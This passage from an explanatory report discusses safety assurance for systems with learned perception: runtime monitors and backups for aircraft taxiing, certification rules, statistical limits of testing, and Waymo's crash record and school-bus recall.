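to stop. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts another 3.5 metres sideways in that distance. To stay within the 8-metre limit, the monitor must trigger the brakes when the aircraft is no more than 4.5 metres from the line. If the position measurement may be wrong by a metre, the threshold drops to 3.5 metres. At half the speed, the aircraft needs only 6 metres to stop and drifts about 1 metre, so the monitor can wait much longer.

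*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a design by the avionics company Collins Aerospace that uses this effect. The backup can either slow the aircraft or halt it. Slowing gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids needless stops on the runway. According to Assured Autonomy, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

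Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one uses GPS. The second detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The third uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, and is the last choice because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 8 metres after 40.

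Cofer deliberately used badly trained networks to test the design. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides give no failure rate, so the demonstration is evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't establish how reliably.

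The three monitors are also less independent than they seem. The image-processing monitor depends on a camera, as the network does, so glare could affect both. The system uses its estimate to reset the GPS position, which could carry an error from the camera into the preferred monitor.

### One unhandled failure in a million

Let λ be the rate at which the learned component fails dangerously, m the share of these failures that the monitor misses or detects too late, and b the share of detected failures that the backup handles badly. The rate of accidents is then

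λ × (m + (1 − m) × b), or approximately λ × (m + b) when both shares are small.

With λ = 10⁻³ per hour and a target of 10⁻⁹, m + b can be at most 10⁻⁶. If the designers divide this equally, the monitor may miss one dangerous failure in two million, and the backup may mishandle one in two million. Brakes that failed once in 100,000 uses would have a failure rate ten times the whole allowance.

A test of the monitor would need dangerous failures for it to catch. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing with 95 percent confidence that it and the backup mishandle fewer than one in a million takes three million of them, all handled correctly. The next table gives the figures for three targets:

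| Target per hour | Failures that may go unhandled | Dangerous failures in the test | Operating hours to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 billion |

The hours in the last column are the same as those needed to test the complete system directly. So although adding a monitor makes the aircraft safer, it does not shorten a test that relies on failures occurring on their own.

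Engineers have two ways around this. They can cause failures on purpose, as Cofer did, and a simulator could produce millions of them. But the monitor's score in the simulator predicts its performance in service only if the artificial failures resemble the real ones, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can also make the monitor so simple that they can check its program line by line or prove that it follows its specification. Cofer's team used a formal specification to derive the program that chooses among the three monitors, along with a proof that the program is correct. The remaining failures are mainly those of sensors and hardware, which engineers know how to measure.

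### Novelty detectors and physical checks

Some monitors are themselves learned. A novelty detector estimates whether an image resembles the training data and raises an alarm if it doesn't. The landing system in the CoDANN project includes such a function. Related methods estimate the uncertainty in the network's output.

These methods are useful for catching unfamiliar scenes, but they seem unlikely to miss only one dangerous failure in a million. A detector that caught 99 percent of these failures would reduce a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour to 10⁻⁵, still 10,000 times the target. The TaxiNet guard, which uses rules mined from the network, only halved the probability of leaving the taxiway. The comparison is a little unfair because the guard filters single images rather than monitoring the aircraft's position, but a factor of two is still far short of the required factor of a million.

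One reason is that a network can be wrong about an ordinary image. A novelty detector will not flag a taxiway that looks like hundreds in the training data, even if the network misjudges the heading. It may also flag an unusual image that the network handles well. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, consider a wrong answer given with high confidence the most critical case. They cite a comparison of uncertainty estimators in which the more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers, but also many correct ones.

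A learned monitor also needs its own training data. If that data comes from the same collection as the network's, both may have the same gaps. Engineers then have to estimate the monitor's miss rate from a sample, so the monitor has the same statistical problem it was supposed to solve for the network. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that designing adequate monitors would be extremely difficult in a real safety-critical system, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks justify the effort.

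Physical checks need no training. An aircraft that taxis at 8 metres per second and points no more than 35 degrees away from the line can move at most 46 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second. If the network's position estimates jump by 3 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, at least one estimate must be wrong.

This check catches sudden errors but not lasting ones. A network that places the aircraft 3 metres too far left in every image produces a smooth, plausible path. Detecting that error requires a measurement from another source, which the GPS monitor provides. GPS errors come from satellites, receivers and reflected signals, while TaxiNet's errors come largely from light and the look of the taxiway. The two are therefore unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at the same time, though designers still have to look for shared causes such as a power failure.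 An outdated airport map would more often stop the aircraft needlessly than hide an error.

Cofer's design also includes a monitor that checks whether images resemble the network's training data, but its role is limited to helping decide when the aircraft can return to normal operation after slowing down or stopping. If it wrongly accepts an image, the monitors that measure position can still intervene.

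### A correction method in simulated driving

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests a method that corrects the output of learned components instead of switching them off. In a driving simulator, a car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. One network detected that car and another detected the lane.

The method uses another neural network to turn the perception system's output into a set of states the car might be in. If the measured distance to the car ahead is 20 metres, for example, the set might include distances from 14 to 23 metres. The method then picks the riskiest state in the set, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and the controller would be safe with perfect information.

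The 54 test scenarios combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks alone, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the car ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe. Corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect information.

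In the other 12 scenarios, the car's true state lay outside the set at some point, so the proof no longer applied. The network that produces the set was trained on about 5,000 examples, and on new test data the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. If the misses, the other 8.8 percent, were independent from step to step, a 50-step run would have only a 1 percent chance of avoiding them. Since 33 difficult runs ended safely, the misses must have come in clusters or usually done little harm.

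The 12 failures were also unevenly spread among the controllers. One had nine, another had three, and the third, which used a simple geometric steering rule, had none. All three drove in the same weather with the same networks, so the gaps in the set can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the first two controllers steered the car into situations where the set was more often wrong, or they had less margin to recover when it was.

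Recovering 73 percent of unsafe runs is a good result for a method that barely slows the car down. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose extreme weather, so the figure doesn't measure how many failures the method would miss in service. But the result illustrates the weakness of a learned safeguard, because the proof is sound but its central condition failed on about one in 11 test examples.

### What aviation regulators accept

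Existing rules don't allow any single failure on an airliner to be catastrophic, so a network can't be the only safeguard against an accident. The development rules are also an obstacle, because they require engineers to trace software back to its requirements and show that it does nothing unintended. Cofer points out that nothing in a network's code can be traced in this way.

The Simplex design fits these rules better because it moves the strictest requirements from the network to the conventional parts. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor, switch and backup need a higher assurance level than the function they protect. If they must meet Level A, current processes still require at least Level C for the network. Any processing that the monitor shares with the network must meet the monitor's level, and designers must show that no failure of the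 network can disable the monitor.

The European regulator classifies applications by the role they leave to people. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers cooperation between humans and the system, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. The levels do not indicate how severe a failure would be, since even advice to a pilot can be dangerous if it is wrong and the pilot follows it.

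The second issue of EASA's concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. EASA later released a proposed third issue for comment, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. As part of a formal rule-making process, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in late 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that these specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the individual branches of aviation. The first proposed rules therefore leave out fully autonomous functions, which the proposed guidance covers.

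Industry is preparing its own standard. According to Forsberg and colleagues, the standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set up groups on AI in 2019. Their joint draft is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Such a standard describes a development process, and it helps a manufacturer gain approval only once the regulator accepts it as a way to comply with the rules.

The United States is considering a different route for software that existing standards don't suit. A manufacturer would have to show that a product has three "overarching properties": its developers have correctly understood what it should do, it does this, and it causes no unacceptable harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report. They had previously used it for a Level D function,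 whose failure has only minor consequences. Their new example is a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown.

Paul and colleagues warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems with learned components. They consider their results promising but call for further work, and their report states that it isn't FAA policy. Researchers have worked out a safety argument in some detail for minor functions, but they have only a hypothetical example for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Designers who want to use a network for those functions today have good reason to surround it with conventional monitors.

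### Functions without a simple backup

Cofer himself raises the main objection to Simplex when he asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are less complex than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS measures the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. But if the network's task is to detect a fuel truck on the taxiway, GPS provides no information about the truck, and nothing in the aircraft's motion reveals it before the impact. The monitor must then detect the truck as well, and if it uses another neural network, the design becomes a pair of redundant channels that may both miss it.

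A different version of Simplex solves part of the problem. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can be complex too. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 fighters and sometimes give unsafe commands, yet the system provably prevents collisions. This approach helps when a controller makes a bad decision about aircraft whose positions are known, but it can't help with an aircraft that no sensor has detected.

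A more promising approach is to give the monitor an easier task. The network may have to recognise a truck and predict where it will go, while the monitor only checks whether something solid is within the stopping distance. Radar or lidar with a conventional program can often do this. Forsberg and colleagues similarly argue that, during landing, detecting an obstacle on the runway matters much more than classifying it correctly. In Tempe, too, simply extending Elaine Herzberg's path would have predicted that she would be in front of the car, early enough for it to brake.

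Such a monitor will sometimes stop the aircraft for a bird or a cloud of steam, and it may miss a flat strip of metal that can burst a tyre. If it catches 99 percent of the obstacles that the network misses, it reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 100. That is enough for some functions of moderate severity but far short of the factor of a million, so the objection to Simplex is largely right for obstacle detection.

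The backup can be a problem even when the monitor works. An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 30 seconds and 900 metres to stop, and something has to steer it all that way. Inertial sensors with the small error from the earlier example would drift by 4.5 metres in that time. At a well-equipped airport, the radio beam of an instrument landing system could guide the aircraft instead. At a small airfield without one, the backup would depend on GPS or another camera.

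## Driverless car fleets: what driving can prove

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over when its perception fails, and stopping in the middle of traffic is also dangerous. Yet Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

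Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that a system can be safe while depending on learned perception. It counts crashes of the complete system rather than multiplying error rates, so it already includes the effects of errors that last for many images or affect several sensors. The evidence is convincing for injuries, but the cars haven't yet driven far enough to establish much about deaths. The record also combines many versions of the software, one of which made cars drive past stopped school buses.

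### How far a car must drive

Two papers published in 1993 described the limits of testing software by running it. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could run a program for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect record predicts. If assessors start out considering all failure rates equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

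t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 10,000, but only about one chance in 100,000 of lasting a billion hours.

Road safety targets are less strict, so testing by driving seems more realistic. A 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, cited by Gottschalk and colleagues, found that demonstrating better-than-human safety takes hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres of driving. The death rate on American roads is roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. By the rule for failure-free tests, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to measure its failure rate by driving alone, which would take a large fleet many years.

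Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to test the perception software itself. They started from German traffic in 2019, when there were 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres:

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | statistics; the high figure includes an assumed factor of 10 |
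| Distance between images | 10 m | 1 m | assumption |
| Statistical margin | 3 | 9.2 | 95% or 99.99% confidence |
| Improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times | assumption |
| Perception's share of the allowed risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | assumption |
| Labelled images needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | result |

The low estimate takes 250 million kilometres at one image every 10 metres, which makes 25 billion images. Multiplying that by 3, 10 and 2 gives 1.5 trillion.

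The high estimate is about 15,000 times the low one. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and the assumptions account for the remaining factor of 5,000. Gottschalk and colleagues call these assumptions ad hoc and ask for more research and public debate on them. They defend demanding a large improvement by pointing out that even a hundredfold reduction in road deaths would leave about 30 a year in Germany, while lightning kills about four people a year.

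Gottschalk and colleagues chose the 10-metre spacing because they expect little correlation between images taken that far apart. But a kilometre of fog would produce 100 images that may be strongly correlated.

Testing for injuries instead of deaths would require roughly 100 times fewer images. A fleet in service also avoids the labelling problem, because people can identify crashes without labelling images.

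### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash counts in the next table follow from its published differences and percentages. The confidence intervals treat Waymo's crashes as random, independent events and the human figures as exact:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
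|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The interval in the top row is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. Even at its lower end, human drivers would have had more than six times as many serious crashes.

Crashes that injured pedestrians also fell, by 93 percent, and those that injured cyclists fell by 86 percent. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions that caused injuries, which fell by 48 percent and make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

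The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those rows.

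Other features of the comparison may favour Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. It isn't adjusted for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Remote staff help the cars in some confusing situations, so the record reflects the whole service and not just its software.

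The small number of serious crashes also makes the result sensitive to missing reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and records the severity as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the data behind its comparisons. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, though in papers by its own researchers. Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence, because they depend on what injured people ask for rather than on what the police write down. In a study of 25 million miles that Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human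 drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars.

This evidence makes it very hard to attribute the whole difference in injuries to chance or a flawed benchmark. Waymo's cars are considerably safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate.

### From injuries to deaths

Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. Over 271.3 million miles, average American drivers would have about three deaths. A fleet that was no safer would have a 5 percent chance of recording none, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo is no worse than average.

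Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the distance driven too short for a statistically significant result. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95 percent confidence. If two were fatal, the limit would be 2.3, about twice the national death rate. That comparison is rough because it compares fatal crashes on city streets with deaths on all American roads.

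Waymo's fleet would have to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate is only a tenth of that of human drivers. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would need another 12 years.

A large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since many crashes cause both. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused these crashes, so the simulations can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of a different kind.

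The limits used in safety engineering are even harder to prove by driving. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time support a rate below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 95 percent confidence. That is 57 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour that Goldman and Tsotsos give for road vehicles. The cars may still meet the limit, because it covers dangerous failures of the vehicle and not crashes that someone else causes. But even a perfect record of this length would be too short to show that they do. That would take 300 million hours, or six billion miles, without such a failure.

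### How a car can be safer than its perception

Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles. Driving that far at 20 mph takes about 74,000 hours, and a single camera recording ten images a second would produce about 2.7 billion images in that time. No image classifier is wrong only once in 2.7 billion images, so nearly all the errors of the car's perception software must occur without causing an injury crash.

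Most errors do no harm because they involve things away from the car's path, disappear before the car has to react, or affect one sensor while another still detects the object. Careful planning also helps, since a car that keeps its distance and slows down near hidden spaces has more time to recover from a late detection.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how much a quick reaction can reduce impact speed. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, where no sensor could have detected her earlier. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's account that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes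 how the car should behave near schools.

*MTBF Model for AVs* offers a way to calculate how many perception errors lead to collisions. It defines a severe miss as one that would change the car's driving decision and could cause a serious or fatal injury. Such a miss leads to a collision only in a dangerous traffic situation, for example when the car ahead is braking, or is slower and less than five seconds away. The collision rate is therefore

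severe misses per hour × share of time spent in dangerous situations.

The researchers estimated that share from drone recordings of German motorways:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous situations, as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting the last column by the driving time gives 19.9 percent, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. Human drivers on German motorways have a serious accident about once in 130,000 hours. For a car to go 100,000 hours between such collisions, its perception can have at most one severe miss per 20,000 hours (5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour).

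A factor of five alone could not make an ordinary detector safe, but far more errors drop out earlier because they aren't severe. In one test, a lidar detector that finds only about 90 percent of objects had severe misses in just 17 of 25,200 sets of measurements, recorded over 1.4 hours. Those 17 came from three separate incidents.

The detector was still far from safe. It had 17 severe misses in 1.4 hours, or about 12 per hour (the paper mistakenly prints "per second"). Under the model, that rate means a collision roughly every 25 minutes. A real car should do much better, because the researchers deliberately chose a simple academic detector and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

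The calculation also treats each of the 17 misses as a new situation. Counting the three incidents instead would give one collision about every 2.3 hours. The model doesn't yet account for the car having less chance to recover after a longer miss.

It also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Heavy rain, for example, could both weaken the sensors and cause sudden braking ahead. If misses were five times as common in dangerous situations, 56 percent of severe misses would lead to collisions instead of 20 percent. The share cannot exceed 100 percent, so this error is at most a factor of five. Wrongly assuming that two sensors fail independently can cause a far larger error.

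### The same mistake in 3,067 cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the road. As in Tempe, the software detected the object ahead but responded wrongly.

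All 3,067 cars with the affected software had the same fault. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. None of the incidents led to a collision, so they would not appear in crash statistics.

A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers only the children on that driver's route, while a software fault can affect every car in the fleet whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. An update can also correct the fault in every car. Waymo installed its correction across the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

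The correction didn't end the violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin, Texas, by late January. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, but Waymo had refused.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. The software correctly requested help, but the human backup failed. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote employee a request to check whether the bus had its signals on. The employee, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

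Some violations may also be older than the August release. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine since May 2025.

Waymo argues that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Its cars encounter thousands of school buses every week, and in Austin human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. But human drivers also encounter far more buses. A fair comparison would need the violations per encounter for both, which Waymo's statement to CBS News doesn't give.

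In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

If the cars met at least 2,000 buses a week over about 20 school weeks, they had at least 40,000 encounters without a citation. By the rule for failure-free tests, this supports a rate below one citation in 13,000 encounters. However, many violations probably go uncited because not every bus has a camera.

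NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fault, in which a Waymo car that detects a flooded lane on a faster road may slow down without stopping. One storm can flood roads across a city, and many cars could then face this problem within a few hours.

Faults like these make the confidence intervals for Waymo's record less reliable, because the intervals treat crashes as independent. A fault introduced in a new release could cause a series of crashes before anyone corrects it, so the relevant sample size is the number of releases, not the number of miles. If Waymo's record covered 60 releases and none had contained a fault that kills people, the rule for failure-free tests would establish only that the next release has at most a 5 percent chance of containing one, however many millions of miles the cars had driven on each release.

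### What remains valid after an update

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The school bus fault was introduced in a software release the next month, so none of that driving could have revealed it.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes per release for reliable results. It points out that researchers study emergency braking the same way, combining systems from several manufacturers. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the effect of Waymo's service so far. To decide whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on a separate process of tests and reviews before the release goes into service.

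A fleet of this size can also collect some evidence on each release. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets, so a release needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it does better. This took seven weeks in October 2025, when the fleet was driving two million miles a week, and less than four weeks by spring 2026. But no release will stay in service long enough to provide similar evidence about deaths.

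Assessors can also use other evidence through Bayesian inference, which combines what they believed beforehand with what they observe. Choosing the prior beliefs is difficult because an optimistic choice can produce any result. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only the prior beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about the rest.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply it to aircraft software. Let p be the assessors' confidence that a program has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each demand. After r demands without a failure, the probability that the next n also pass without one is

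[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ].

The assessors then use whichever value of q makes this probability lowest. The next table shows the result for a confidence of 90 percent, together with the formula from the beginning of this section, in which assessors start with no knowledge of the failure rate:

| Future demands compared with past ones | Starting with 90% confidence | Starting with no knowledge |
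|---|---|---|
| Equal | 97.4% | 50% |
| 10 times as many | 92.7% | 9% |
| 100 times as many | 90.5% | 1% |

The middle column never falls below 90 percent, because a program without faults keeps working however long it runs. The method explains how regulators can reasonably approve a type of airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although it may make 100 million flights in total. At first, regulators need only enough confidence for six months with a small fleet. If there are no failures in that time, they can use that record as evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

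Learned components don't fit the method directly, since nobody can be confident that a perception network has no faults. Assessors could instead start from the belief that its failure rate is very low. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that a release has at most one fatal crash per billion miles, and it then drives 50 million miles without any. Assuming the worst about the remaining 10 percent, the chance that the next 50 million miles also pass without a fatal crash is at least 93 percent. The result depends heavily on the initial 90 percent confidence, which assessors must justify by other means.

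A new release starts with no miles of its own, though evidence from earlier releases can help justify it. To carry over the old results, engineers have to show that the change made nothing worse. They can replay recorded drives and run simulations, but these mostly test for problems someone has thought of.

Installing the release in a few cars first is a cautious form of bootstrapping that works best for frequent faults. The school bus fault led to about one citation per million miles. If Waymo had tried the release in 5 percent of its cars for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles, with a one-in-three chance of at least one citation. If a fault killed someone once in 100 million miles, the same trial would have a 99.6 percent chance of passing without a death.
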